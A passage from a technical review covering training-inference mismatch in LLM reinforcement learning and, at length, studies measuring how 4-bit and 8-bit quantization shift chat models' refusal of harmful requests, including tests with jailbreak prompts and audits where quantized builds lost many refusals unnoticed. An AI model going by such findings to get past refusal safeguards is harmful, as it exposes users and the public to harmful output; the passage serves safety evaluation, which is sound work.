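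Recomputing token probabilities in the training engine fails because the probability in the formula isn't the one that produced the token. Using the inference engine's probability fixes that, but the gradient still improves the training engine's version of the model, not the inference engine's. In the first ten updates of a separate run, 17.3% of token probabilities moved in the wrong direction given the sign of their advantage, compared with none under VeXact. In the run with recomputed probabilities, the estimated distance between the old and new models, a common warning signal, looked normal for about 700 steps while the reward was already falling.

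### Number formats, learning rates and expert routing

Qi and colleagues attribute the mismatch between the generation and training software to the number format. Most developers train in BF16, a 16-bit format that covers a huge range but spaces its values widely. The next value above 1 is about 1.0078 in BF16 and about 1.0010 in FP16, an older 16-bit format, so FP16's spacing is eight times finer. They measured a mismatch over whole answers that was about 24 times smaller with FP16.

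To compare training methods, Qi and colleagues collected 1,460 mathematics problems that a 1.5-billion-weight model already solved between 20% and 80% of the time. A model trained with a sound method should eventually solve nearly all of them. With BF16, plain GRPO peaked at 73% in one training framework and 84% in another before collapsing. With FP16 for both text generation and gradient computation, training reached 99%, and the choice of method hardly mattered. The original model scored about the same in either format, so a better starting point doesn't explain the gain.

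Zhang and colleagues disagree that this is mainly a precision problem. Their Qwen3-4B-Base runs collapsed around step 300, as the mismatch and gradient noise grew together. Cutting the learning rate from 0.000001 to 0.0000001 suppressed the mismatch, and a fixed rounding error could not explain that effect. Switching to FP16 did not prevent the collapse.

A low learning rate throughout would make training slow, so Zhang and colleagues propose a schedule based on the length of the model's answers. In their runs, the average length suddenly tripled at around step 110 for the 4-billion-weight model and step 90 for the 8-billion-weight model. The schedule multiplies that step number by about 1.8 to set an interval, then halves the learning rate once per interval until it reaches a tenth of its starting value. Intervals of 204 steps for the smaller model and 160 for the larger worked best. The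 factor of 1.8 comes from only two related models, so it is at most a starting point for tuning.

To find where large disagreements arise, Yu and colleagues compared the engines' log-probabilities for the most likely tokens at 6,000 positions. In a model without experts, 0.003% of these differed by more than 0.5, but in a mixture-of-experts model 9.87% did. A tiny numerical difference can make the router choose a different expert, which changes everything computed afterwards. On average, the engines chose different experts in 3.69 of 24 layers. Even where they chose the same experts in every layer, 4.51% of the log-probabilities differed by more than 0.5. Yu and colleagues therefore call routing a major amplifier of the mismatch but not its only source. *Stabilizing MoE Reinforcement Learning by Aligning Training and Inference Routers* (2025) calls routing the primary source of instability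 in mixture-of-experts models, but routing can't explain the collapses in models without experts.

The results conflict most over FP16, which is easy to try but doesn't reliably prevent a collapse. Qi and colleagues found that it helped in every model they tested, including Qwen3-30B-A3B. But Zhang and colleagues' run collapsed even with FP16, and in Yu and colleagues' smallest model, FP16 raised the average score only from 30.99% to 31.02%.

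The evidence on learning rates is easier to reconcile with the VeXact results. Removing the rounding differences was enough to prevent a collapse with VeXact, and lowering the learning rate was enough in the experiments by Zhang and colleagues. Both would work if mismatch biases the updates and the biased updates move the model to weights where the engines' results differ more. Removing the mismatch or making the updates smaller would interrupt this loop.

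Li, Zhou and Lan (2026), in *On the Origin and Evolution of Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, looked for such a loop by splitting the error into disagreement between the engines at the same weights and policy lag, which arises when the inference engine keeps using old weights while training continues. With an 8-bit inference engine, the disagreement stayed at about 0.02 per token throughout training. Policy lag grew a hundredfold and did feed back into later updates.

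This seems to contradict Zhang and colleagues, who saw mismatch grow without any lag. But Li, Zhou and Lan trained for only 40 steps, mostly on models with 0.6 and 1.7 billion weights. The collapses above came after hundreds of steps, so these shorter runs can't rule out a slower loop.

### Weighting, truncating and discarding

The most common remedy is to weight each token by the importance ratio k, its probability under the training engine divided by its probability under the inference engine. If those probabilities are 0.30 and 0.05, the token gets a weight of 6. A few much larger ratios can dominate a whole batch, so truncated importance sampling caps the weight, often at 2, while masking drops any token whose ratio is too large. Both methods reduce noise but add some bias.

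Results vary a lot between set-ups. Capping each token's weight only delayed collapse in Qi and colleagues' experiments, but it prevented collapse in Zhang and colleagues'. Zhang and colleagues' masked runs still collapsed. Masking whole answers kept Qi and colleagues' BF16 training stable, but progress was slow and stopped at 95%. In the VeXact experiments, capping token weights at 2 and rejecting answers with too much total mismatch gave results close to those of the zero-mismatch run. Choosing the thresholds would have been hard without that run for comparison.

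A fixed cap also treats tokens unevenly. Yu and colleagues show that k − 1 = (1 − p)(e^ε − 1), where ε is the difference between the engines' log-odds for the token. If ε is 1, k is 2.37 for a token with p = 0.2 but only 1.02 for one with p = 0.99. A cap of 2 cuts the first and ignores the second, although the engines disagree equally about both. Their method, CIS, replaces the fixed cap with 1 + 2.3(1 − p), which sets the same limit on ε for every token with p up to 0.995. Above that, the cap stays at about 1.01, so the limit on ε is looser. They trained three mixture-of-experts models on school mathematics problems, with three random seeds each. These are the average scores on five mathematics benchmarks, in percent:

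| Correction | Qwen1.5-MoE | DeepSeek-V2-Lite | Qwen3-30B-A3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30.99 | 35.83 | 68.26 |
| Exact ratio | 32.48 | 35.47 | 68.72 |
| Fixed cap | 31.40 | 36.02 | 69.14 |
| Masking outside a fixed range | 34.18 | 36.73 | 68.99 |
| FP16 | 31.02 | 36.07 | 68.53 |
| CIS | 34.78 | 37.16 | 69.88 |

CIS beats the next-best method on all three, but by less than a point. Someone who already uses masking would probably gain little by switching.

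The right correction also depends on the source of the error. Score centering subtracts, at each position, the average gradient that the inference engine's choices would produce. Li, Zhou and Lan tested it on a number puzzle with the 0.6-billion-weight model, which reached 46.5% accuracy with matched engines. With an 8-bit inference engine, accuracy was also 46.5% with score centering, but 26.4% without correction. With an engine that kept its initial weights, score centering reached only 12.2%, and adding importance weights raised this to 32.0%. Systems whose inference engine uses outdated weights therefore need to update them often enough, whatever correction they use.

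Qi and colleagues estimate that the additional forward pass for importance weights adds about 25% to the compute needed for training. The weights also don't close the deployment gap. They reweight the data as if the training engine had generated it, so training optimises the surrogate more accurately, but users still get the inference engine's version of the model.

### Making the engines agree

Routing replay, which applies only to mixture-of-experts models, records which experts the inference engine chose and makes the training engine use the same ones. The router still receives gradients. *Stabilizing MoE Reinforcement Learning* reports that replay substantially reduced the mismatch between the engines and gave better results than existing methods. The main drawback is having to store and move the records. If each token uses four experts in each of 24 layers, a 10,000-token answer involves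 960,000 choices. Replay doesn't remove the other rounding differences between the engines.

Bitwise-identical kernels remove the mismatch completely. They have to fix the order of every sum, even when the engines split the work differently. *Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes* does this by adding partial results in a fixed tree, such as (a + b) + (c + d), whether one graphics card holds all four numbers or two cards hold a pair each. With these kernels, vLLM and FSDP gave identical probabilities. (The same kind of noise can also affect comparisons between two builds.)

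Making the engines agree exactly slows them down, because fast kernels get much of their speed from choosing the order of operations freely. *Miles v0.1* (2026) describes a training system with an exact mode and reports a run on Qwen3-4B-Base in which the difference between the engines was exactly zero. Generation took longer, and the reward curve matched that of the ordinary run without improving on it. Exact agreement is therefore most useful for finding out whether mismatch is causing a problem, and it may not be worth the slowdown in a run that is already stable.

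### Generating answers at 8 bits

Some developers accept more mismatch to save time. Qiu and colleagues at NVIDIA generate answers in FP8, an 8-bit floating-point format. After every update, their system rounds the new weights in blocks of 128 by 128, each with its own scale, and loads them into the inference engine. This made generation 10–20% faster for an 8-billion-weight model without experts and 30–50% faster for Qwen3-30B-A3B. Also storing the attention data for earlier tokens at 8 bits raised the smaller model's gain to 44%.

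With token weights capped at 2, the smaller model learned about as well as it did with BF16 generation. Without the weights, its accuracy was noticeably lower. In a longer run of the mixture-of-experts model that combined FP8 generation with BF16 training, the mismatch grew until training crashed at around step 700, despite the capped weights.

Using FP8 for training as well as generation solved this. The run closely followed the one that used BF16 throughout, and both reached a final AIME 2024 score of roughly 55–60%. This is some evidence against the view that low precision is the root cause, since lowering the precision of training made it more stable. Stability here seems to have depended on the two engines rounding in similar ways. FP8 training didn't make the updates noticeably faster, so the benefit was mainly stability.

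Qiu and colleagues make two exceptions to this recipe. They keep the router at 16 bits, because rounding it to 8 bits made the engines' choices of experts differ more. They also use a different 8-bit format for gradients, with a wider range and coarser spacing. When they used the forward-pass format for gradients too, training collapsed after about 500 steps, because many gradients in the expert layers were too large for that format.

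## Comparing a quantized build with its original

Small rounding differences also make it hard to tell what quantization has done to a finished model. Suppose a tester sends the same request to a 16-bit chat model and to its 4-bit build, and the original refuses but the build complies. Quantization may have made the model less likely to refuse in general, or refusing and complying may have been so close to equally likely on this prompt that almost any small change would have switched the response. To distinguish these explanations, the tester needs many prompts, a count of the changes in each direction, and an estimate of how many answers change for reasons unrelated to 4-bit rounding.

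### Shift and churn

The basic design gives both models the same prompts and compares the replies in pairs. Kaya (2026), in *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, did this with 562 harmful requests and the chat model Qwen2.5-3B. A second language model, acting as the judge, labelled each reply as harmful or not. These are the numbers of prompts:

| | 4-bit reply harmful | 4-bit reply not harmful |
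|---|---|---|
| Original reply harmful | 68 | 33 |
| Original reply not harmful | 68 | 393 |

The shift is the build's rate of harmful replies minus the original's. The original gave 101 harmful replies (18.0%) and the build gave 136 (24.2%), so the shift is +6.2 points. Churn is the share of prompts on which the two models' labels differ. Here 68 labels changed to harmful and 33 changed from harmful, so churn is (33 + 68)/562, or 18.0%, which equals the original's harmful rate only by coincidence. Changes in opposite directions cancel in the shift but not in churn, so a build with 50 changes each way would have a churn of 17.8% and a shift of zero.

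Using the same prompts for both models makes the shift more precise, because the prompts on which they agree add no noise. For n prompts, the standard error is:

√((churn − shift²)/n)

With 562 prompts, 10% churn and a shift near zero, the standard error is 1.33 points, which gives a 95% interval of about ±2.6 points. If each model had received its own random set of 562 prompts, and both models had rates of about 20%, the interval would have been about ±4.7 points. Narrowing the paired interval to ±1 point would take around 3,800 prompts.

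The same arithmetic helps in planning a test. *Pre-Registering the Detectable Effect* (Zhuang, Li and Fan) adapts a standard sample-size formula to 4-bit benchmarks. A test with n prompts has an 80% chance of detecting a shift of about 2.8 × √(churn/n) at the usual 5% significance level. At 10% churn, that is 3.7 points with 562 prompts but 8.9 points with 100, so a 100-prompt safety test would usually miss a shift of five points.

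The exact McNemar test checks whether a shift could be due to chance. It uses only the prompts whose label changed and computes the probability that a fair coin would split them at least as unevenly. If ten labels change and seven go one way, that probability is 34%, which is no evidence of a shift. If nine go one way, it is about 2%. For the split of 68 to 33 above, it is below 0.1%. Anyone who tests several builds also has to correct for the number of tests, as Kaya did.

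A non-significant result doesn't show that the quantized build behaves like the original, since the test may have been too small to detect a difference. Kaya called two models equivalent only if the 90% interval for the shift lay entirely within ±5 points.

### An 8-bit build as a null

A churn of 18% sounds alarming, but it means little without a comparison. An 8-bit build provides one, because its weights are so close to the original's that a tester can usually expect no real change in behavior. These are Kaya's results for three chat models in the same type of test:

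| | Qwen2.5-3B | Llama-3.2-3B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8-bit replies identical to the original's | 8% | 35% | 7% |
| 8-bit churn | 9.6% | 10.1% | 3.0% |
| 8-bit shift (points) | +0.7 | −1.2 | −1.2 |
| 4-bit churn | 18.0% | 18.5% | 8.0% |
| 4-bit shift (points) | +6.2 | 0.0 | −1.6 |

The 8-bit builds reworded most replies and changed up to a tenth of the labels, but none of their shifts differed significantly from zero. Llama-3.2-3B had the highest 4-bit churn and no shift. Churn alone is therefore not evidence that quantization made a model more or less likely to refuse.

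Running the same 16-bit weights twice gave identical text, so these changes did not come from random variation between runs. Kaya attributes them to greedy decoding, in which the model always picks its most likely next token. A tiny change in the weights can alter one early token, and the rest of the reply depends on that token. Sampling tokens at random causes about as much churn as 4-bit rounding does. Two sampled runs of the original Qwen2.5-3B disagreed on 15.1% of prompts, and two of Llama-3.2-3B on 18.9%.

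Churn is much lower in models that pick from a fixed list of options instead of writing text. *Chinese Decision* (2026) compares 8-bit and 16-bit versions of three such models on 307,900 decisions. The two versions of each model agreed on about 99% of them, and accuracy changed by at most 0.018 points. Even without quantization, merging a fine-tuning adapter (a small set of additional weights) into the 16-bit model changed 0.45–0.68% of decisions, compared with 0.81–1.08% for 8-bit rounding.

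The 8-bit build still needs checking before it can serve as a null. Khan and Tiwari (*Sirius-Tiamat*, 2026) converted a 421-million-weight decision model with PyTorch's built-in 8-bit method, and 30% of its decisions changed. Nearly all the damage came from one type of layer, and keeping that type at full precision cut the share of changed decisions to 2.9%.

### The noise floor

A comparison can also go wrong when more than the weights changes. People often run the original in one inference engine and the quantized build in another, on a server they have restarted in between. Blagojevich and Sunderland (2026), in *The Noise Floor of a Quantization Comparison*, measured how many decisions such differences change without any quantization. They used two decision models from Cloudflare, Clef-flash with 9 billion weights and Clef with 27 billion, and gave each the same 2,400 questions. The numbers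 are changed decisions:

| What changed | Clef-flash | Clef |
|---|---|---|
| Restart of llama.cpp, 16-bit | 0 | 0 |
| Restart of vLLM, 16-bit | 0 | 4 |
| Restart of vLLM, 8-bit (FP8) | 5 | 0 |
| Restart of vLLM, 4-bit (NVFP4) | 20 | 22 |
| Engine, from Transformers to llama.cpp | 6 | 16 |
| Engine, from Transformers to vLLM | 8 | 13 |
| Batch size, from 1 to 8 | 8 | 15 |
| Kernel for one type of layer | 10 | 14 |
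| Quantization to 8 bits (Q8_0) | 21 | 25 |
| Quantization to 8 bits (FP8) | 51 | 39 |
| Quantization to 4 bits (Q4_K_M) | 139 | 84 |
| Quantization to 4 bits (NVFP4) | 139 | 136 |

Both 4-bit formats changed far more decisions than any other source of change. Q8_0 changed only slightly more decisions than a restart of the NVFP4 build did, but its 21 and 25 changes are a real effect of rounding, because restarting llama.cpp, the engine that ran Q8_0, changed none. An 8-bit build is a reasonable null for the shift, but it doesn't measure the noise of the test equipment.

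On both models, FP8 changed more decisions than a restart did, and a change of engine mattered less than 8-bit quantization. Blagojevich and Sunderland had expected the opposite of both results.

The version of the Transformers library in the study chose among three kernel implementations depending on which packages it could import, and it didn't report which one it used. On a shared machine, someone who installs an unrelated package could therefore change about as many decisions as a restart does.

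A single restart is not enough to measure the noise. When Blagojevich and Sunderland started Clef's NVFP4 build a third time, it differed from the second run on 4 decisions and from the first on 22. All three runs differed from the original on nearly the same number of decisions (137, 139 and 137), so restarts mostly affected which nearly tied decisions changed. The differences from separate sources also don't simply sum. Clef-flash's FP8 build differed from the original on 51 decisions in the same engine but on only 47 when the engine changed too.

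They therefore recommend running both models in the same engine, restarting the build more than once, recording which kernel ran, and reporting changed decisions as well as accuracy. On the full set of 31,275 questions, the Q4_K_M build of Clef got only six fewer right than the original, but it changed 1,000 decisions. Of these, 436 went from right to wrong, 430 from wrong to right, and 134 from one wrong answer to another.

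The noise floor will differ in other setups. The study covered two related models on one type of machine. The vLLM runs handled 16 requests at once, so some of the restart noise may come from how vLLM grouped them.

### Why some decisions flip and others don't

Most flips happen on questions where the original gave no option a high probability. Clef-flash gave its top option a probability below 70% on 16.3% of questions, and these accounted for 86% of the NVFP4 build's flips and all of the Q8_0 build's. The NVFP4 build also flipped on 11 of the 18,125 questions where the original gave its top option a probability of at least 90%.

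The margin expresses this more precisely. If a model scores one answer at 2.0 and another at 1.4, the margin m is 0.6, and the decision flips if rounding moves the difference by more than 0.6 in the wrong direction. Suppose these movements follow a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation σ. Then:

P(flip) = Φ(−|m|/σ)

Here Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below x. A tied decision flips half the time. The probability of a flip falls to 15.9% when the margin equals σ and to 2.3% when it is twice σ.

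In *The Vulnerability Window*, Shewale, Kumar and Yadav (2026) tested this formula on reward models, which score answers so that a developer can train on the better ones or select the best of several. They estimated σ by measuring how much 4-bit rounding changed each margin. For a one-billion-weight model in the 4-bit NF4 format, σ was 0.87, so two answers with scores 0.87 apart should switch order about one time in six.

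Between 89% and 100% of the flips occurred at margins below twice σ. But the formula predicted too many flips in all 30 combinations of reward model and format. For the one-billion-weight model, it predicted that 7.3% of decisions on new pairs would flip, but only 3.8% did. It predicted too few flips for some chat models acting as judges, which choose between two answers instead of scoring each one. One with three billion weights flipped 37.6% of its decisions, compared with a predicted 23.6%. The formula is therefore useful for identifying which decisions are at risk, but not for calculating the overall flip rate.

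Measuring churn directly gives a better estimate for similar data than the formula does. With 200 problems for calibration, the measured rate was off by 0.99 points on average, compared with 2.35 for the formula. The formula did better on a different type of data because it accounts for the new margins, which a measured churn rate can't do. Churn can vary a lot with the data. Rounding Khan and Tiwari's model to 4 bits changed 4.3% of decisions on questions like those it was trained on, but 21.4% on questions from public benchmarks.

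Another predictor is the KL divergence, a common measure of how far apart two models' probabilities are. *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models* (2026) relates flips to its square root, so a build with half the KL divergence of another should have about 70% as many flips. For example, versions of Gemma 3 that Google prepared with QAT had 29–57% of the KL divergence of ordinary 4-bit versions, but 55–77% of the flips.

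### Noise, shrinking margins and offsets

The formula treats rounding as noise around an unchanged margin. In *Which Decisions Low-Bit Quantization Breaks, and How to Predict Them* (August 2026), Wu, Dhiman and Koshiyama argue instead that quantization shrinks margins roughly in proportion to their size. According to Blagojevich and Sunderland's summary of the work, the fitted shrinkage predicted flip rates across 16 models with a median error of 1.0 point.

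Shrinkage alone can't flip a decision, since a positive margin multiplied by 0.8 is still positive. But it makes the decision easier for noise or a constant offset to flip. With Gaussian noise of standard deviation 0.5, shrinking a margin from 1.0 to 0.8 raises the probability of a flip from 2.3% to 5.5%.

Shrinkage seems common in quantized models, but other evidence for it is mixed, so a tester can't assume it. *HiFA4* (2026), which studies 4-bit attention calculations, reports that simple rounding narrowed the margin between the two highest-scoring options even on questions that all the tested versions answered correctly. Shewale and colleagues also saw margins shrink, but including the shrinkage in their formula improved predictions in only 17 of 30 cases. In Khan and Tiwari's model, the margins moved by a constant offset instead of shrinking.

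When quantization changes a close decision, the model usually picks the original's second choice, which is often a mistake the original already made occasionally. *Flat Score, Amplified Failures* (2026) describes this pattern in models that call software tools. Quantization made their existing errors more frequent, and only 0.18% of the failures were new.

The distribution of margins also affects the shift. Suppose a model refuses 900 of 1,000 requests and complies with 100, and noise flips 5% of each group. The model then complies with 45 requests it had refused and refuses 5 it had complied with, so compliance rises from 10% to 14% even though the noise was equally likely to flip either kind of answer. *QuantiBias* (2026) argues similarly that if most margins favour declining to endorse a stereotype, coarser rounding can only increase the rate of endorsement. A significant shift therefore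 doesn't establish that the rounding error is special, because random changes to the weights might have had the same effect.

### Quantized reward models and judges

Churn in a reward model matters more than the model's benchmark accuracy suggests, because other systems act on its individual decisions. Shewale and colleagues tested eight reward models and three judges on RewardBench, which has 2,985 pairs of answers in which one is known to be better. Depending on the model and format, 4-bit rounding changed 1.1–12.3% of the reward models' decisions. One judge, Qwen2.5-7B, changed 6.4% of its decisions, but its accuracy rose by only 0.07 points because 94 decisions got worse and 96 got better.

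Larger reward models were more stable. In the NF4 format, the share of decisions with a margin below twice σ fell from 24.9% at 0.6 billion weights to 7.0% at 8 billion.

In one test, a reward model chose the best of 64 answers to each of 1,000 mathematics problems, once at 16 bits and once at 4. The two versions differed by only 0.03 points in RewardBench accuracy, yet they picked different answers on 50.3% of problems. Most of those answers reached the same result by different routes, so the final result differed on only 4.5% of problems. The harm was clearer when the wrong answers had been written to be persuasive. Round-to-nearest quantization made 146 decisions worse and 54 better across four small reward models. But NF4 quantization made two models from another family harder to fool, with 13 decisions worse and 41 better, so whether quantization helps or hurts has to be measured for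 each build.

A judge in a safety test can go wrong in the same way, and Kaya's main judge was a 4-bit model. If a 16-bit judge scores the original and a quantized copy of that judge scores the quantized build, some of the measured churn will come from the difference between the judges. Using the same judge for both models avoids this, although that judge can still score either model's outputs incorrectly.

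Human labels can detect such errors, but labelling every pair is slow. Kaya labelled all 250 pairs on which the judge had given the two replies different labels, plus 25 random pairs from each of the other two groups for each model. The pairs appeared in random order and did not show which build had written which reply. Each labelled pair counted for as many prompts as it represented.

The human labels matched the judge's on 78%, 81% and 90% of replies for the three models. The judge labeled 21.1% of Qwen2.5-3B's replies harmful, compared with 38.3% in the human labels. Much of the gap came from replies cut off at the 128-token limit. If such a reply had clearly begun to comply, Kaya usually labeled it harmful, whereas the judge tended to do so only if the reply contained the harmful content itself.

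As a result, the estimated shift for Qwen2.5-3B is +6.2 points with the judge and +19.4 with the human labels. The human-label estimate has a very wide interval, from +6.0 to +33.4. The judge had marked both replies harmless for 393 prompts, and Kaya labelled only 25 of those pairs, so each one stood for about 16 prompts. A different verdict on a single pair could move the estimate by almost three points. The direction of the shift is much better established than its size. Among the pairs where the judge had marked only one reply harmful, the human labels marked only the build's reply harmful 34 times and only the original's 9 times.

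### Two shifts in opposite directions

Kaya tested all three models in two ways. In one setting, the start of a compliant reply was already in place, and the model had to continue it. In the other, the model wrote the whole reply itself, to 400 prompts designed to get around refusals. These are the 4-bit shifts towards harmful or compliant replies, in points:

| Setting | Qwen2.5-3B | Llama-3.2-3B | Qwen3-4B |
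|---|---|---|---|
| Continuing a reply | +6.2 | 0.0 | −1.6 |
| Writing the whole reply | −2.3 | −10.3 | +3.8 |

Only the shifts of +6.2 and −10.3 were significant after correction for the number of tests. Llama-3.2-3B complied with 45.0% of the prompts at 16 bits and 34.8% at 4 bits, with no significant change at 8 bits. Combining the three models in the first setting would have hidden the effect on Qwen2.5-3B, because the pooled changes split 138 to 112, a difference that chance alone would often produce.

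The 400 prompts were new. On an earlier set of 200, Llama-3.2-3B's shift had been −14.5 points and Qwen3-4B's +10.0. Both shifts were smaller on the new prompts, and Qwen3-4B's was no longer significant. Effects often shrink when a researcher chooses the largest ones to retest, which is a good reason to keep some prompts in reserve.

Llama-3.2-3B's 4-bit build also refused more harmless requests that were worded like attempts to get around its refusals (15.2%, compared with 9.5% for the original), so it was not simply safer.

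General loss of ability doesn't explain the shifts either. Kaya measured this loss as the drop in the average log-probability a build gives each token of the original's harmless replies. Of the three models, Llama-3.2-3B had the smallest drop at 4 bits but the largest shift. The 4-bit format MXFP4 caused the largest drop, yet it changed Qwen2.5-3B's rate of harmful replies by only −0.7 points.

### Shuffled, mirrored and rescaled errors

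Kaya then asked whether any change to the weights of the same size would have had the same effect. To find out, Kaya computed the rounding error of every quantized weight and built 16-bit models with altered versions of it. Take a weight of 0.17 that rounds to 0.20, an error of +0.03:

- The mirrored build reverses the error and uses 0.14.
- The half-size build uses 0.185 and the double-size build 0.23.
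- The shuffled builds swap the errors at random within each group of 64 weights.
- The Gaussian builds use random noise with the same overall size in each row of the weight matrix.

If shuffled and Gaussian errors moved a model in the same direction as the real error, the direction would be a property of the model. If they didn't, it would depend on the pattern of that particular error. Kaya ran each model in the setting where it had shifted. These are the shifts in points:

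| Version of the error | Qwen2.5-3B | Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|
| Real 4-bit build | +6.2 | −10.3 |
| Real error added to 16-bit weights | +4.8 | −10.7 |
| Half-size | +2.7 | −5.8 |
| Double-size | +10.7 | −17.8 |
| Mirrored | −3.0 | +3.7 |
| Shuffled (three versions) | +2.7, −1.8, +0.9 | −7.3, −1.0, −6.0 |
| Gaussian (three versions) | +2.0, +1.1, −2.5 | +6.5, +0.3, +0.8 |

The six random versions produced an average shift of +0.4 points for Qwen2.5-3B and −1.1 for Llama-3.2-3B, both close to zero. Scaling the real error up or down changed the shift almost in proportion, and mirroring the error reversed the shift's sign. Neither mirrored shift is significant on its own, but each differs clearly from the real build's shift. Kaya concludes that both models' shifts depend on the specific rounding error.

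The evidence is stronger for Qwen2.5-3B than for Llama-3.2-3B. Llama's shuffled versions average −4.8 points, nearly half the real shift, so part of its effect may come from a general tendency to refuse more when its weights are disturbed. Averaging Llama's real and mirrored shifts cancels the part of the effect that reverses when the error is reversed, and leaves −3.3 points, about a third of the total. With only three versions of each type, it is hard to say more.

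The change in refusal depends on the specific error, and 4-bit rounding need not have a consistent effect. One shuffled version moved Llama-3.2-3B by −7.3 points and one Gaussian version moved it by +6.5, so each build probably has its own shift, whose direction can't be predicted from the number of bits. That may be one reason other audits of refusal disagree.

The half-size error raised Llama-3.2-3B's perplexity on the original model's replies by only about 0.5%, which a developer would probably ignore, but compliance fell by 5.8 points. A check of perplexity or likelihood can therefore miss a substantial change in refusal.

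Other 4-bit methods gave different results. AWQ reproduced Qwen2.5-3B's shift (+4.8 points) but not Llama-3.2-3B's (+1.0). GPTQ lowered Llama-3.2-3B's compliance by 5.2 points, and its Qwen2.5-3B build was too damaged to test. Q4_K_M, Ollama's usual default, produced no significant shift in either model, although it changed 15.8% of Qwen2.5-3B's labels and 11.5% of Llama-3.2-3B's. Size doesn't explain the lack of a significant shift, because a Qwen2.5-3B build with the same 5.0 bits per weight but a different rounding scheme shifted by 4.1 points. Kaya recommends 8 bits where memory allows, and otherwise testing each build against its original.

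These results come from three small models by two developers, with greedy decoding and short replies. Kaya was the only human annotator and labelled only the first setting, so Llama-3.2-3B's shift was measured by automatic judges alone. With a second judge, Llama Guard, the measured drop was 7.2 points. The study did not cover builds made with QAT, and the signs and sizes of these shifts shouldn't be assumed to hold for other models.

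## What audits of refusal after quantization have found

Developers usually test a model's refusals before they quantize it. *The Model You Audit Is Not the Model You Ship* (Ferrara, 2026) describes how people then apply the full-precision results to the quantized model and rarely check it again. Among researchers who have checked, some found that 4-bit models lose most of their refusals, while others found that quantization makes little difference or even helps slightly.

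The disagreement goes back several years. *Preserving Fairness and Safety in Quantized LLMs Through Critical Weight Protection* (2026) cites a 2024 finding by Kumar and colleagues that heavy post-training quantization (PTQ) made models easier to attack, while moderate quantization could make them harder to attack. In several studies, including Hong and colleagues' *Decoding Compressed Trust* (2024), compression changed trust-related behavior although general performance stayed acceptable. These studies cast doubt on skipping the safety test when quality scores hold up.

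### Builds that kept their quality and lost refusals

Sahil Kadadekar tested that shortcut in *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* (June 2026). The audit covers six models with 1.2 to 7.6 billion weights, in GGUF formats from 16 bits down to Q2_K and in 4-bit AWQ and GPTQ builds. Kadadekar measured quality on ordinary tasks such as summarizing, mainly with BERTScore, which compares the meaning of a text with that of a reference answer.

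Kadadekar looked for builds whose BERTScore fell by at most 2 points while refusal of harmful requests fell by at least 10. Nine of the 51 combinations of model and format met both conditions, and a tenth narrowly missed the limit on quality. These are the changes in points:

| Model | Build | BERTScore | Refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | GPTQ | +8.49 | −68.18 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | AWQ | +8.27 | −61.82 |
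| phi-2 | GPTQ | +3.21 | −55.45 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | AWQ | −0.83 | −22.73 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | GPTQ | 0.00 | −20.91 |
| Mistral-7B | AWQ | −1.46 | −15.91 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | Q3_K_S | +0.98 | −13.64 |
| Mistral-7B | GPTQ | −0.26 | −12.27 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Q2_K | +2.39 | −12.27 |
| Mistral-7B | Q2_K | −2.12 | −11.36 |

The table includes seven of the eleven AWQ and GPTQ builds. Two of the other four, both made from Qwen2.5-1.5B, also lost many refusals, but their BERTScore fell by about 13 points, so a quality check would have caught them.

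Refusal rates changed much less in the GGUF builds than in the GPTQ and AWQ builds. When a language model judged the replies, the rates changed by at most 2.7 points for Q4_K_M, 8.2 for Q3_K_S and 16.4 for Q2_K, compared with 51.4 for GPTQ and 56.8 for AWQ. The number of bits can't explain this difference, because Q3_K_S uses fewer bits per weight (about 3.5) than the AWQ and GPTQ builds (about 4).

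### How far to trust the large falls

The refusal changes in the table come from software that searches replies for typical refusal phrases. Banterhearts' *Technical Report 134 v3* (2026), from the research project that produced the data, also gives some of the judge's figures. The refusal rate of the Llama-3.2-1B GPTQ build fell by 68 points according to the phrase search and by 44 according to the judge. For the phi-2 GPTQ build, the phrase search found refusals in only 3.2% of replies, but the judge found them in 41.9%. Some builds evidently still refuse in words the software doesn't recognise.

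The choice of measure also affects which builds count as dangerous. Llama-3.2-1B's Q3_K_S build is in the table because of a 13.6-point fall, but no Q3_K_S build changed by more than 8.2 points by the judge's labels. The choice of judge seems to matter less. Claude Sonnet 4 relabelled 11,470 replies and agreed with the first judge on 89.9% of them, and all ten classifications stayed the same.

Banterhearts reports that 18.3 points is the smallest change its tests could reliably detect. Five of the ten falls are smaller than that. They may well be real, but the audit doesn't establish it. A paired analysis would have been more sensitive. The falls are all multiples of 1/220, which fits a test of 100 direct requests and 120 jailbreak prompts (prompts designed to get around refusals). With 220 pairs and 20% churn, the formula in the previous section gives a detectable shift of about 8 points.

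According to Banterhearts' *Technical Report 125 v3* (2026), the GGUF builds ran in Ollama and the AWQ and GPTQ builds in the Transformers library. The 16-bit and 8-bit baselines were GGUF files, so comparing any AWQ or GPTQ result with them involves a change of inference engine as well as weights. Changing engines altered less than 1% of decisions in Blagojevich and Sunderland's tests, far too few to explain a fall of 60 points. But if the two programs also formatted the conversation differently, the effect on refusals could be much larger.

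Some of the builds may have been faulty. The two project reports give different explanations for the higher BERTScore of the 1-billion-weight Llama builds. One attributes it to degenerate, repetitive output that happens to score well. The other claims that the builds write better text because they comply with harmful requests, which can't be right, since the BERTScore came from ordinary tasks. These builds are therefore poor examples of models that stopped refusing but otherwise still worked. The phi-2 build is a better example, since it still scored 54.4% on MMLU and 71.0% on ARC, a set of school science questions.

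Kaya's results also suggest that the individual build matters more than the method. Kadadekar's AWQ and GPTQ builds of Llama-3.2-3B had refusal rates more than 20 percentage points below the original's. Kaya's AWQ and GPTQ builds of the same model showed no such loss, and one of Kaya's other GPTQ builds was broken. Kadadekar's audit is good evidence that a 4-bit build can lose many refusals unnoticed, but weak evidence that AWQ and GPTQ generally cause this. The audit's finding on Q4_K_M is more secure, because Kaya also found no significant shift in that format.

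### A screen based on refusal phrases

Kadadekar also proposes using the Refusal Template Stability Index to choose which builds need a full safety test. The index measures how much a model's way of refusing has changed. It uses the share of refusals that start with the model's most common opening, the share whose opening appears in no other refusal, how evenly refusals are spread across the different openings, and the average length of a refusal.

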